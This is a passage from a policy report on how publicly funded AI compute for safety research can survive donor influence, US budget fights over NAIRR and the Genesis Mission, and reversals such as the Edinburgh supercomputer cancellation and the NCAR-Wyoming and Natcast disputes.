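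Donors could influence research that tests their own products in several ways. If a team used OpenAI's credits to study whether OpenAI's models deceive their users, and got an embarrassing result, the company could decline to renew the credits. Its terms of use could also forbid some of the tests from the start. Researchers who hope for more credits may even choose questions less likely to embarrass the company without being asked. This would be the hardest influence to detect, because studies that were never done leave no record.

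The risk depends on the donor. A chipmaker has less to lose from a bad result about a model than the company that sells the model. Safety researchers could therefore accept hardware from Nvidia with less worry than model access from OpenAI, although Nvidia also benefits when people trust AI and buy more of it.

Companies contribute to Genesis and also gain money and influence from it. GovConWire reports that IBM will provide up to $50 million in access to quantum computers and lead one of the Department of Energy's projects. A $293 million funding round required large teams to include an industry partner. According to Wilkinson, companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations did.

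That partly reflects the rules, and it does not show that companies received most of the money or chose the research topics. The evidence of capture would be better if reviewers had preferred weak proposals from donors to strong ones from other applicants, or if the department had dropped a line of research because a donor objected.

### What private partners add

Private partners bring money that governments have not offered. Nvidia's pledge to Genesis is almost 30 times the $35 million that NSF awarded for NAIRR's permanent centre. The EU hopes its €10 billion of public money will attract €20 billion from investors.

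They may also be faster, though this is less certain. A gigafactory has to open within 18 months of its contract. If the EU signs contracts in the second half of 2027, the first sites should open by early 2029. That is about a year after the first part of Britain's £750 million machine, but the sites would be much larger.

The gigafactory contracts also avoid the most damaging problem at Clinch River, where the utilities had promised a modest sum and the government was left with almost all of the overrun. In the EU's scheme, the consortium pays for construction and running costs, and public payments start only when the site is working and has passed a technical audit. If a site costs 20% more than planned, the EU does not have to take the difference out of its research budget. The consortium could still ask for a rescue, and a government that had already announced a national gigafactory might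 find it hard to refuse.

A site with paying customers could also survive a hostile budget. If a parliament stopped buying computing time after five years, the operator could sell it to someone else and stay open, while a machine that relies on a yearly vote might have to close. However, the surviving site would be a commercial data centre, and the researchers would have lost access to it. Paying customers help researchers only if the public share survives too, for example because governments have signed long contracts for it or own some of the chips. The regulation would have let the EU own part of each site's computing infrastructure for at least five years, but the tender was for computing time instead.

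By 31 January each year, gigafactory operators will have to give the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the EU's computing time in the previous year. If the board publishes enough of this, outsiders could see whether public users got the hours they had paid for and whether large research jobs had to wait. For donated credits, it would be evidence of donor influence if projects that criticised a donor's model lost their credits at renewal more often than equally good projects on other subjects.

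## Yearly funding fights in the United States: NAIRR and the Genesis Mission

Company gifts to NAIRR and the Genesis Mission supplement federal money that Congress has to provide every year. No law establishes either programme, and as of 7 December 2026 neither had a full-year budget for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. NAIRR has support in both parties but very little money. Genesis has far larger plans, and Congress has so far refused to fund the most expensive one.

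### How NAIRR outlived the order behind it

Academics such as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li spent more than five years asking for a national research cloud, according to Tech Brew (2025). President Biden ordered a pilot in his October 2023 executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, and NSF launched it in January 2024, planning to run it for two years. To start quickly, NSF and its partners used existing supercomputers, including Delta, Frontera and Anvil (listed in NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*), and companies added credits.

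When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order on AI safety, which had started the NAIRR pilot, but NSF kept the pilot going. That July, the administration endorsed NAIRR in its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which aimed to beat other countries in AI. Later that year, NSF invited proposals for a permanent operations centre and presented the centre as direct support for the plan.

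The pilot ran past its planned end in January 2026, and on 1 September NSF chose the San Diego Supercomputer Center to lead the operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center in Austin. The award is $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year, according to the San Diego centre's own announcement, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). Reports of $35 million a year are wrong.

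The money pays mostly for people and software. The centre's staff will run a single web portal for NAIRR, coordinate the agencies, companies and universities that supply its resources, and train and support users. Their listed duties don't include buying computers. Bruch says the strategy is to "integrate leading existing capabilities rather than build isolated infrastructure". This is sensible for $7 million a year, and many researchers need the help, but the portal can only share out chips that others provide.

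The chips come from other parts of the budget. The Texas centre leads the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a new NSF supercomputing project for all of science and engineering. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) would provide $81.45 million for one year of the facility's construction, more than 11 times the yearly award for running NAIRR. NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which supports shared computing for researchers, awarded $249 million in fiscal 2025, according to NSF slides (2026).

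Given these figures, a reported $400 million increase for NAIRR in fiscal 2026 is hard to believe, because it would have exceeded the whole office's awards from the year before. NSF's 2027 request does not confirm the increase, since its table of AI spending lists 2026 as "TBD" and its AI chapter gives no separate figure for NAIRR.

### Deep cuts that Congress refused

Trump's request for fiscal 2027 would give NSF $3.96 billion in ordinary yearly funding. That is 54.7% less than in 2026, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026), which implies a 2026 budget of about $8.75 billion. AI would do better than most subjects. NSF planned to spend $965 million on it in 2025 and requested $655 million for 2027, a fall of about a third, so AI's share of the agency's budget would rise from roughly 11% to 17%. (NSF warns that the AI figures may overlap with other categories.)

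A president's budget request only starts a negotiation with Congress, which largely ignored the previous request. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* shows that Congress gave NSF 124% more for fiscal 2026 than Trump had requested, though still 3% less than in 2025. The yearly budget cycle, which looks like a weakness for public science, in this case let Congress reject a cut that the president would have made if he had set the budget alone.

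Congress is less able to protect individual projects. In April 2025 NSF began terminating grants en masse after investigators from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting body, judged them too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some of these grants funded AI work, including deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. The researchers lost their money without a vote in Congress, and a NAIRR allocation for unwelcome safety research could be cancelled in the same way.

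### What the CREATE AI Act would secure

Supporters in Congress have tried to make NAIRR's future more secure through the CREATE AI Act. The bill cleared committees in both chambers in 2024, as Axios (2024) reported, but never became law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced it in the House in March 2025 as H.R. 2385. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved an amended version 29 to 0. By early September LegiScan's *US HB2385* showed no further action, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027.

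The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026) is weaker than the unanimous vote might suggest. It would require NSF's director to establish NAIRR only after finding the pilot successful, and it sets no test of success and no deadline. (A Senate bill, S. 4441, would require NSF to set up NAIRR within a year, according to Congress Docket, an unofficial tracker.) Other federal agencies could contribute computing time or money "as practicable and appropriate", but would not have to. NSF could charge users fees but would have to offer a free tier, whose size would depend partly on how much money Congress provided.

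The bill also doesn't specify a sum, though specifying one might not have helped much. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal 2026, and Congress appropriated less than half of it. For 2027 the same law authorizes $18.9 billion, nearly five times what Trump requested.

The law would still be worth having. Lewis found that agencies created by statute tend to outlast those created by executive action, and once NSF had established NAIRR under the Act, a later president could not abolish it with an order. The operator would have to publish a report on NAIRR's performance every year, so outsiders could see if it shrank. Eligible users would include universities, non-profit institutions, federal agencies and small companies that have received federal funding. An independent non-profit that tests AI models could therefore apply for time, but large technology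 companies could not unless NSF and the White House science office added a new category of user.

The bill would protect safety research less than it protects NAIRR itself. Its three purposes for NAIRR are to advance AI research, train American workers in AI and expand the country's research capacity. NSF currently also wants NAIRR to advance the interpretability, security and trust of AI, but the bill does not include that goal. It mentions safety only in connection with training new users and reviewing NAIRR's resources. A future director could stop prioritizing safety research without breaking the law.

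NAIRR might also become law as part of a broader AI bill drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill would also put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, into law. According to Roll Call (2026), the draft would override many state AI laws. Being part of a large package helped the James Webb telescope in 2011, but it could hurt NAIRR, since members who like NAIRR might vote against the package to protect their states' laws.

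### Genesis in its first year

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, aiming to double American scientific productivity within a decade. The Department of Energy could start at once because it already had national laboratories, supercomputers and a research budget. In December it announced $320 million for AI projects, largely at those laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

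Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science and director of Genesis, told Axios that the programme had attracted more than 5,000 proposals by June 2026, about two and a half times the department's next-largest response (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). The programme ended its first year with 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). The last round included $159 million for 12 larger projects, on subjects such as fusion energy, enzyme design and rare-earth metals.

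The White House requested much more for fiscal 2027. It proposed a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum in the Department of Energy, with $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge National Laboratories, according to a university newsletter, *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*.

Both chambers rejected the $1.2 billion, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, even though Trump's own party controlled both at the time. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft with up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices.

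The Senate draft's figure covers only the Department of Energy in one year, whereas the headline figure of more than $5 billion for Genesis combines promises from about 15 agencies. Those promises will be difficult to keep if Congress cuts the agencies' budgets or tells them to spend the money on something else.

Gil seems to understand this. In June Gil told Axios that to survive future political trouble, Genesis needed larger appropriations for research and a bipartisan law making the programme permanent. In November Gil described Genesis to Wilkinson as a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own.

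### Waiting for 11 December

The next funding deadline is 11 December, and it has little to do with AI. By 1 September, Congress had passed a stopgap law that runs until then and had left the full-year budget until after the midterm elections. In *Congress Punts Government Funding Fight Until After the Midterms*, Kalra (2026) expected the elections to shape the outcome. Federal funding had already lapsed twice in 2026.

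By the end of November, few people expected Congress to pass full-year bills before the deadline. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee, said he had heard colleagues discuss only another stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). The White House suggested an end date of 31 March and sent Congress a list of extra funding to include. Trapnell mentions missile defence and firefighting from that list, but not Genesis.

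*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate majority leader John Thune took a first procedural step on 3 December towards combining the stopgap with the annual defence policy bill and a farm bill. Talks on the package also involved limits on military action against Iran.

Congress still had no deal on 7 December. House Republican leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill, and the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, called the Senate's plan "a mess", as Rosenberg (2026) reports in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. Without one, a shutdown would begin on Saturday 12 December, and it would probably delay new awards more than it disrupted machines that NSF or the Department of Energy had already paid universities and contractors to run.

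Another stopgap would affect the two programmes differently. NSF would go on spending at about the 2026 rate, more than twice the rate in Trump's request, so a delay would be much better for NAIRR than the president's proposed budget. Genesis could keep its existing projects going, but the Department of Energy would find it hard to start building seven new supercomputers, because stopgap laws usually forbid new programmes. By the end of March half the fiscal year would be over, and the $1.2 billion plan would have to compete with the next year's request.

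### The complaint from other scientists

On 22 July 2026 the White House announced the $5 billion in commitments to Genesis. The same day its senior science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, and lawmakers asked about the cuts (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Many scientists could reasonably conclude that Genesis was growing at their expense.

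The Department of Energy's budget request supports this suspicion. The budget of its Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's research in physics and related fields, would fall by 13% to $7.3 billion, according to the university newsletter. (Harvard puts the cut at 15%.) A 13% cut is about $1.1 billion, almost as much as the White House wanted for the new AI and quantum office. If the new office's money was to come out of the $7.3 billion, the other programmes would have lost about twice that amount.

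NSF planned something similar on a smaller scale. Its request would close the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences. To support Genesis, new investments in its national AI institutes would go to AI for science and to the overlap between AI and quantum computing. The institutes would have less new money for research on why AI models fail than for research that uses AI to design materials, although NSF also planned to keep funding work on interpretability and control.

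Gil disputes reports that the department is diverting research money to Genesis, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Much of the evidence for diversion concerns plans that Congress has not approved, so it cannot prove that any took place. Congress cut the department's research-related funding by only 0.4% in fiscal 2026, but money could still be diverted within a nearly flat budget. New Genesis awards from such a budget must either replace other research or relabel work that the department would have funded anyway. Determining which happened would require comparing grants in each field before and after Genesis began, and the published totals are too coarse for that.

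The complaint could hurt Genesis even if it is unfair. Members of Congress are poorly placed to judge whether a supercomputer is good value, but they can easily repeat a scientist's criticism. Physicists who spoke out against the Super Collider gave its opponents in the House criticism to repeat, which let members who wanted to save money claim to be defending science.

Genesis also has many disappointed applicants, since fewer than 6% of the proposals became first-year projects, on the figures above. These applicants may want a bigger programme so that they can win next time. If their ordinary grants also shrink, they are more likely to want the money returned to those grants. They work at universities across the country, whereas the seven proposed machines would go to two laboratories.

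Gil could reduce this risk by getting Congress to fund Genesis on top of the existing research budget, and he has been asking for more money. But the administration he works for keeps proposing cuts to other research.

### NAIRR and Genesis compared

The main political differences are these:

| | NAIRR | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | NSF programme without a law of its own | Executive order |
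| Who benefits | About 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states | 297 projects at national laboratories, universities and companies |
| Support in both parties | Sponsors from both, and a 29–0 committee vote | No law yet, and both chambers rejected its largest request |
| Dependence on one president | Began under Biden and continued under Trump | Has existed only under Trump |

NAIRR does better on most of these points, and its survival in 2025 is the best evidence. A new president from the other party kept it even though he revoked the order behind it, was looking for programmes to cut and had a friendly majority in both chambers. This may be partly because NAIRR was cheap and companies made most of the contributions. It also helped that the pilot suited a plan for American leadership in AI as well as it had suited a plan for safe AI.

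NSF is trying to spread NAIRR's benefits further. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes possible state or regional hubs that would combine computing with training, and NSF now has a programme for them that involves state governments, industry and philanthropy. A hub with a building and a few dozen jobs in a member of Congress's district could win more support than a web portal. But small sums spread across many states did little to save the Super Collider, and NAIRR's benefits to each state are probably smaller still.

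The most likely bad outcome for NAIRR is that it survives with very little to offer. Closing it would save almost no money and annoy people in every state, so Congress may never do it. But Congress could leave it with only a portal, a help desk and whatever computing time NSF and the companies could spare. That would not be much better than cancellation for a safety researcher who needs a thousand chips for a month.

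Genesis has the opposite problem, because its hardware is likely to outlast the programme. Argonne and Oak Ridge had supercomputers long before Genesis, and a future president who disliked it would still have the laboratories' expensive machines and the staff to run them. The obvious course would be to keep the machines, drop the name and change the research priorities. This could help or hurt safety research, which has never been the main aim of Genesis.

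Partners may make closing Genesis outright less attractive. In June 2026 the department agreed a $1 billion partnership with Japan, according to Axios. The Genesis consortium had more than 340 members in July, including 157 companies and 142 universities, as Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. (Gil told Wilkinson in November that only about 70 organisations were participating, so the two counts must use different definitions.) But joining a consortium requires little, and it is unclear how many members would lobby for Genesis if it were in trouble.

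NAIRR's managers have started to link it to Genesis. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, said the operations centre was specifically aligned with Genesis. This is a natural thing to say to an administration that cares a great deal about Genesis, and it may bring NAIRR more resources. It also risks tying a programme with support in both parties to one identified with a single president.

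### What the midterms might change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control on 3 January. Hakeem Jeffries is expected to become speaker of the House. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto their bills.

The new majority will probably write the first full-year budget for Genesis, because a stopgap into February or March would leave the 2027 spending bills for it to finish. Democrats have little reason to fund a Trump programme for its own sake, but they want to restore research funding and the White House wants money for Genesis, so they could trade one for the other. That deal would also address the complaint from other scientists. If the talks fail, Congress can keep extending the 2026 budget, which would protect ordinary research fairly well but leave Genesis without its new machines.

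The change of majority may matter less for NSF than it seems. Republicans had already rejected cutting the agency's budget by more than half, so Democrats would mainly continue that policy.

The CREATE AI Act should have a reasonable chance of passing in the new Congress. Its sponsors come from both parties, Trump's plan endorses NAIRR, and the office of Rep. Lofgren, the leading Democrat on the House Science Committee, welcomed the June vote and hoped the bill would reach the president before the end of the year. However, the bill also had broad support in 2024 and did not pass. The main obstacle is probably floor time, since few leaders will set aside a day for a small research programme. The bill may need to be attached to a larger one, but Rosenberg does not name it among the measures competing for inclusion in the December package.

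If Lewis's finding about agencies applies to both programmes, divided government should keep them fairly safe for the next two years. Genesis faces greater danger in January 2029, when Democrats could hold the presidency and both houses. It began while Republicans controlled all three, and such a complete reversal greatly raised the risk for the agencies Lewis studied. NAIRR's pilot began under a Democratic president and a divided Congress, and it has already survived two years of full Republican control.

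This gives Gil a good reason to seek a law from the new Congress rather than wait for a friendlier one. A Genesis law that Democrats passed and Trump signed would have bipartisan support, which should make it harder to repeal.

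## Governments that reverse course: the Edinburgh supercomputer and NCAR-Wyoming

A law would make it harder for a president to abolish Genesis or NAIRR, but it might not stop an agency from replacing the people who run them. The Trump administration replaced those running a semiconductor research centre in 2025 and tried to do the same at a working supercomputer in 2026. Cancelling a project is easier in Britain, where a new government can drop its predecessor's project without asking Parliament.

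### Edinburgh's machine, cancelled and revived

In March 2023 Britain's Conservative government promised £900 million for AIRR and an exascale computer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. In October it chose Edinburgh as the site for the exascale computer, and in November it promised another £500 million for AI computing. The University of Edinburgh spent £31 million on a building to house the exascale computer.

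Labour won the general election in July 2024 and in August shelved £1.3 billion of these plans, made up of £800 million for Edinburgh and £500 million for AIRR. It did not cut AIRR's first machines, including Isambard-AI, which already had funding and suppliers.

Ten months later, in June 2025, Labour chancellor Rachel Reeves promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at the same university. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* calls it "a very similar initiative". The new promise was at least £50 million smaller than the old one, before adjusting for inflation. Reeves presented it as an investment in Scotland and in economic growth.

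The two parties still disagree about what Labour cancelled. DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the £800 million but never formally allocated it in the department's budget, and Conservatives have repeatedly disputed this. Both may be partly right, because the spending review then in force set budgets only to March 2025, and most of the bills for a machine that nobody had ordered would have come after that. The Conservatives could therefore have meant to provide the money even though most of it was not yet in any budget.

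Even so, Labour did not have to cancel the machine. It was about to write the budgets for the following years and could have funded the machine in them, as it did in June 2025.

### Two projects at £750 million each

British news about a £750 million supercomputer can refer to either of two projects. One is the Edinburgh machine, which EPCC says is for general science, including aircraft engineering, extreme weather and drug discovery. The other is the new AIRR machine, for which DSIT began looking for a host in July 2026. Its £750 million appears to be the new funding for a national AI supercomputer that Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026) reported a month earlier as part of the government's AI Hardware Plan.

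The Edinburgh project is further along. Building work began in earnest in 2026, so the earlier £31 million building evidently did not leave the site ready for a machine. EPCC (2026) expects the service to start in the first quarter of 2028. But the buyers were still choosing a system in autumn 2026, so much of the £750 million was probably not yet under contract.

The government has also committed to expanding AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI alone would be about 109,000 chips of the same type, less than a tenth of the expected size of xAI's Colossus 2.

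Some of the money for this expansion is now under contract, which would make it harder for a later government to withdraw. On 7 December the government announced £146.8 million in awards to three chip developers, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, whose systems will go into AIRR, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Awards £146.8 Million AI Hardware Contracts to Three Firms* (2026). If the awards come out of the £400 million that DSIT set aside for novel and specialised chips, they commit more than a third of it.

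Officials expect the contracts to support more than 450 British jobs, which could give AIRR some defenders outside the universities. But researchers write most of their AI software for Nvidia's chips and would have to adapt it.

### What the delay cost

The cancellation probably delayed the Edinburgh machine by ten to twenty months. Ten months passed between the loss of the money in August 2024 and Reeves's promise to restore it. If none of the work done before the cancellation was useful afterwards, the delay was the full twenty months between the original choice of Edinburgh and that promise. The second project should take about 32 months from promise to service. At that pace, the first would have opened in mid-2026.

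If the new machine runs for six years, £750 million buys £125 million worth of computing a year, so roughly £100–210 million worth will arrive late. The loss is smaller than that, because the government also pays later and should get better chips for its money.

Safety researchers probably lost more from the AIRR cut, since AIRR is the system designed for AI. At Isambard-AI's costs, £500 million would buy about 9,000 chips and run them for five or six years. If those chips had been working by mid-2026, AIRR users, including the UK AI Security Institute, would have had about 120 million extra chip-hours before the new AIRR machine starts to open in early 2028. This estimate is rough because the government had not published a detailed plan for the £500 million.

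### A working supercomputer in Wyoming

Edinburgh lost a planned supercomputer, whereas the NCAR-Wyoming Supercomputing Center in Cheyenne had been open for more than 13 years when NSF decided to take it away from its operator. The center belongs to the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), a weather and climate research centre based in Boulder, Colorado. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a non-profit consortium of 129 colleges and universities, has run NCAR for NSF since 1960.

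The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (2026), in which Judge R. Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer. The centre has a supercomputer called Derecho, a cluster for AI and data analysis, and large data stores. In one year it served 3,752 researchers from more than 400 institutions. UCAR spends nearly $30 million a year running it and supporting its users, and 60 people work there full-time. The Air Force, the Navy and the federal weather agency all use its modelling. These users did not stop NSF from acting, although supporters of public compute often hope that such users will protect a machine.

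In November 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) began considering plans to break up NCAR. On 15 December President Trump attacked Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, for refusing to release Tina Peters, a former county clerk in prison for offences connected with the 2020 election. The next day OMB's director, Russell Vought, announced on social media that NSF would break up NCAR. Nobody had told NCAR or UCAR in advance. A senior White House official suggested that Coloradans might be better served if their governor wanted to work with Trump.

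On 23 January 2026 NSF asked the public for ideas about NCAR's future, with replies due by 13 March. But on 4 February NSF's acting chief of staff instructed an official to pursue a transfer of the computing centre to the University of Wyoming. Eight days later NSF wrote to NCAR that it "has decided to transfer stewardship" of the centre. The letter also barred NCAR and UCAR from commenting publicly on the restructuring without NSF's approval. In March an NSF official answered "Because NSF has said so" when UCAR's leaders asked him for the reason.

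### Why the judge blocked the transfer

UCAR sued on 16 March under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets federal courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under this test, the agency has to give reasons for its decision and connect them to the evidence, but the judge does not assess whether the decision was wise.

NSF mainly argued that it had not made a final decision, so a court had nothing to review. It said that it had no workable proposal from a new operator, that UCAR's agreement was still in force, and that UCAR might have misinterpreted its officials. Jackson rejected this because NSF's letter announced a decision and ordered NCAR to prepare new budgets and operating plans to carry it out, and choosing the next operator was a separate step.

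On 1 June Jackson ruled that UCAR was likely to win, for two reasons. NSF had never explained the transfer, and its records showed no dissatisfaction with how UCAR ran the centre. NSF had also ignored its own consultation. It estimated that it had received about 2,500 responses and admitted that it had not yet properly considered them.

Internal government documents mentioned possible reasons for the decision, including UCAR's diversity programmes and the use of its research to support climate policies. NSF had not relied on these reasons when it acted, so the judge could not use them to uphold the decision. They also matched the decision poorly, because under NSF's plan UCAR would keep its research and lose only the operation of the computers. Jackson thought the timing supported an inference that the decision was partly retaliation against Colorado.

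UCAR also had to show that waiting for a full trial would cause harm that money could not repair. Eight people had left its computing laboratory between December and April, and another 25 had left other parts of the organisation since late January. Many, though not all, blamed the uncertainty. UCAR expected recruiting and training each replacement to take six months to three years. NSF could not name any concrete harm from leaving the centre where it was.

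The University of Wyoming, which stood to gain the centre, filed a brief against the injunction, arguing that UCAR's contracts could move with the machine. This complicates the idea that a host region will defend a public computer. Wyoming had good reasons to want the centre to stay open but no particular reason to want UCAR to run it.

UCAR holds title to the centre, but this gave it limited protection. Its agreements allow NSF to order a transfer of ownership, and one of them names the University of Wyoming as a possible recipient. Ownership helped UCAR show that it would suffer financial harm, but would probably not have stopped a transfer that NSF had explained properly.

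### What the injunction leaves open

A preliminary injunction preserves the existing arrangement while a case continues. Jackson found that UCAR would probably succeed on one of its four claims and did not need to decide the others. NSF could still try again by reading the responses and writing a reasoned decision. Jackson acknowledged that the agency might have reached the same decision by a proper process.

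The order protects only the computing centre, not the rest of NCAR. It does not require Congress to pay for a new machine when Derecho wears out, and it cannot make former employees return. *A judge said the Trump administration can’t dismantle a weather research center* (Waldman, 2026) warned in its headline that the damage might already be done.

In early December 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's *University Corporation for Atmospheric Research v. National Science Foundation* (2026) listed no later ruling in the case. The wider fight over NCAR has moved to other lawsuits. On 20 August the Environmental Defense Fund sued to stop NCAR's closure, which it called politically motivated, according to SEJ's *Lawsuit Seeks to Block Closure of Top Federal Climate Research Center* (2026). The group says the administration lacks the authority to close NCAR, according to Clark's *Lawsuit challenges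 Trump effort to quash climate research* (2026). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NSF, White House Sued for Refusing to Release Records* describes another suit the group has joined, over government records about the plans.

### Natcast, an operator that did not sue

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center. The Biden administration wanted the centre to last for decades and arranged for a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) quotes a former government adviser as saying this was partly to keep the operator "separated from the vagaries of annual government funding".

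On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, the Department of Commerce signed a ten-year agreement with Natcast. It promised to pay Natcast every year and whenever Natcast reached certain milestones. It also gave up the right to end the agreement at will, a right it describes as standard in government contracts.

On 25 August, seven months into the agreement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared it void and moved to take back about $7.4 billion, most of which Natcast had not yet received. The Department of Commerce had announced up to $6.3 billion for running the centre. The higher figure covers the whole agreement, which also included a pilot plant for packaging chips. Natcast had two weeks' notice, according to Goetzel.

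The department's legal case rests on the Government Corporation Control Act, which bars agencies from creating a corporation to act as an agency unless a law specifically allows it. The CHIPS Act required a centre but did not mention a corporation to run it. Lutnick (2025) argued that Biden's officials had in effect created Natcast themselves. They chose the committee that selected its board, and they wrote a 250-page guide to setting it up, including draft bylaws that Natcast adopted almost word for word. Lutnick reasoned that if Natcast was illegal, the agreement was too. A week later, the Department of Justice (2025) published an opinion concluding that Commerce had exercised "undue control" over the people who incorporated Natcast.

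Natcast's defenders also have a case. The Justice Department had informally told the Biden administration that the plan was legal, and its new opinion had to explain why that advice was wrong. In *'Semiconductor slush fund'* (Mui, 2025), former officials said the department had moved slowly because it was trying so hard to follow the law. The government also had less drastic options. The secretaries of commerce and defence could have agreed to end the arrangement for the centre, or Commerce could have replaced the operator if it neglected its duties.

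The hard legal question is how much an agency can help a private organisation before it has created a government body. The guide and the draft bylaws seem to weaken Natcast's legal position, but they also included rules against conflicts of interest, which the public would want from anyone handling billions of dollars. Commerce could have reduced the legal risk by leaving the founders alone, but it would have been less sure that they would spend the money properly. Congress could have avoided the problem by authorising the corporation in the CHIPS Act.

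Natcast gave up without suing, so no court has ruled on the dispute. It laid off more than 90% of its 110 employees, according to Mui. Its roughly 200 members included Nvidia, Intel and Apple, but many companies were seeking money from the same department and were afraid to complain. The Genesis consortium's hundreds of members could be equally quiet if a future administration turned against it.

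A lawsuit might have worked, since a divided federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 for several non-profits that had sued after the Trump administration cut off their money for clean-energy projects. However, AP (2026) reported that the ruling was on hold to allow an appeal to the Supreme Court.

But Natcast would have had a harder case than UCAR, because Lutnick gave three pages of reasons, whereas NSF had given none. The Supreme Court had also just made it harder to recover cancelled grants. *Grant Terminations and Court of Federal Claims Litigation* (Robbins, Henthorne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court left in place a lower court's ruling against the policies behind nearly $1 billion in cancelled health research grants, but did not let that court restore the grants, because such claims probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. The Court of Federal Claims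 mostly awards money, which may come too late to save a research team.

### Which protections held

An announcement alone gave a project the least protection. Labour shelved the machines that the Conservatives had only promised and kept the AIRR machines that suppliers were already building. This is one reason to prefer a smaller machine under contract to a larger one that a government has merely announced.

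Signed agreements had mixed results. UCAR's agreement gave it duties and property that a court could protect. Natcast's was supposed to be harder to cancel, but it failed as soon as the government challenged its legality. UCAR had worked with NSF for 65 years, while Natcast was a new body that got its main agreement in the last week of an outgoing administration, which made the agreement easy to portray as an attempt to constrain the next president.

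NAIRR's operations centre is safer in this respect because NSF chose an existing university centre to lead it. A future NSF director could still move the work elsewhere, but could not plausibly argue that the operator was illegal from the start.

Buildings protected these projects less than their cost might suggest. The £31 million spent on Edinburgh's building did not prevent the cancellation, although the site and its experienced staff may have made the revival easier. A working machine is more useful in a dispute, because its operator can show a judge exactly who would suffer if it changed hands. The three research sites Natcast had chosen also fared differently. The one in Albany, New York, belonged to a complex that had existed since 1997 and had $1 billion from the state, and its managers expected to continue without Natcast. Arizona State University's facility was still a plan, and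 Natcast stopped trying to secure a site.

It also helped that both main parties wanted the research. Labour revived the Edinburgh project because it too wanted a national supercomputer. The Commerce Department kept the semiconductor money for semiconductor research, but Zhang reports that it cancelled federal funding for the three sites and began asking applicants how taxpayers could get a financial return. Former officials expected less exploratory research and more product development.

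Administrative law helped UCAR most, and UCAR still had its supercomputer six months after the ruling. But its opponent was unusually careless. A more careful agency that wanted to remove safety researchers from a public machine could ask for comments, wait for the deadline and give a plausible reason, such as higher demand from other fields. The researchers would then have a much weaker case than UCAR's, especially if they had only an allocation of computing time and no agreement with the agency.

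## What it costs to keep AI hardware current for decades

Even if a court stops an agency from taking a supercomputer away from its operator, the machine's chips will still become outdated. CERN can use the same tunnel for decades, but a public AI machine that opens in 2028 will probably need new chips by about 2034 and again by about 2040. Each time, the government in office will have to decide whether to buy them.

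### How long chips last

AI chips rarely wear out before their owners retire them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google's cloud service retired its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and Microsoft's cloud service retired the V100 after eight, though the chips still worked. NCSA, the University of Illinois's supercomputing centre, replaced only 0.36% of its chips of one model and 0.82% of a newer model per year.

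A chip can still work perfectly and be a poor choice for training a leading model. Epoch AI measured the time between each chip's release and the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest of its day. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5, but the sample included only five recent chip designs. Public buyers often start using chips well after release. The H100 came out in 2022, and Isambard-AI, which uses the same design, was completed only in 2025. If the design follows the median, it had about a year left as a choice for training the largest models when Isambard-AI opened.

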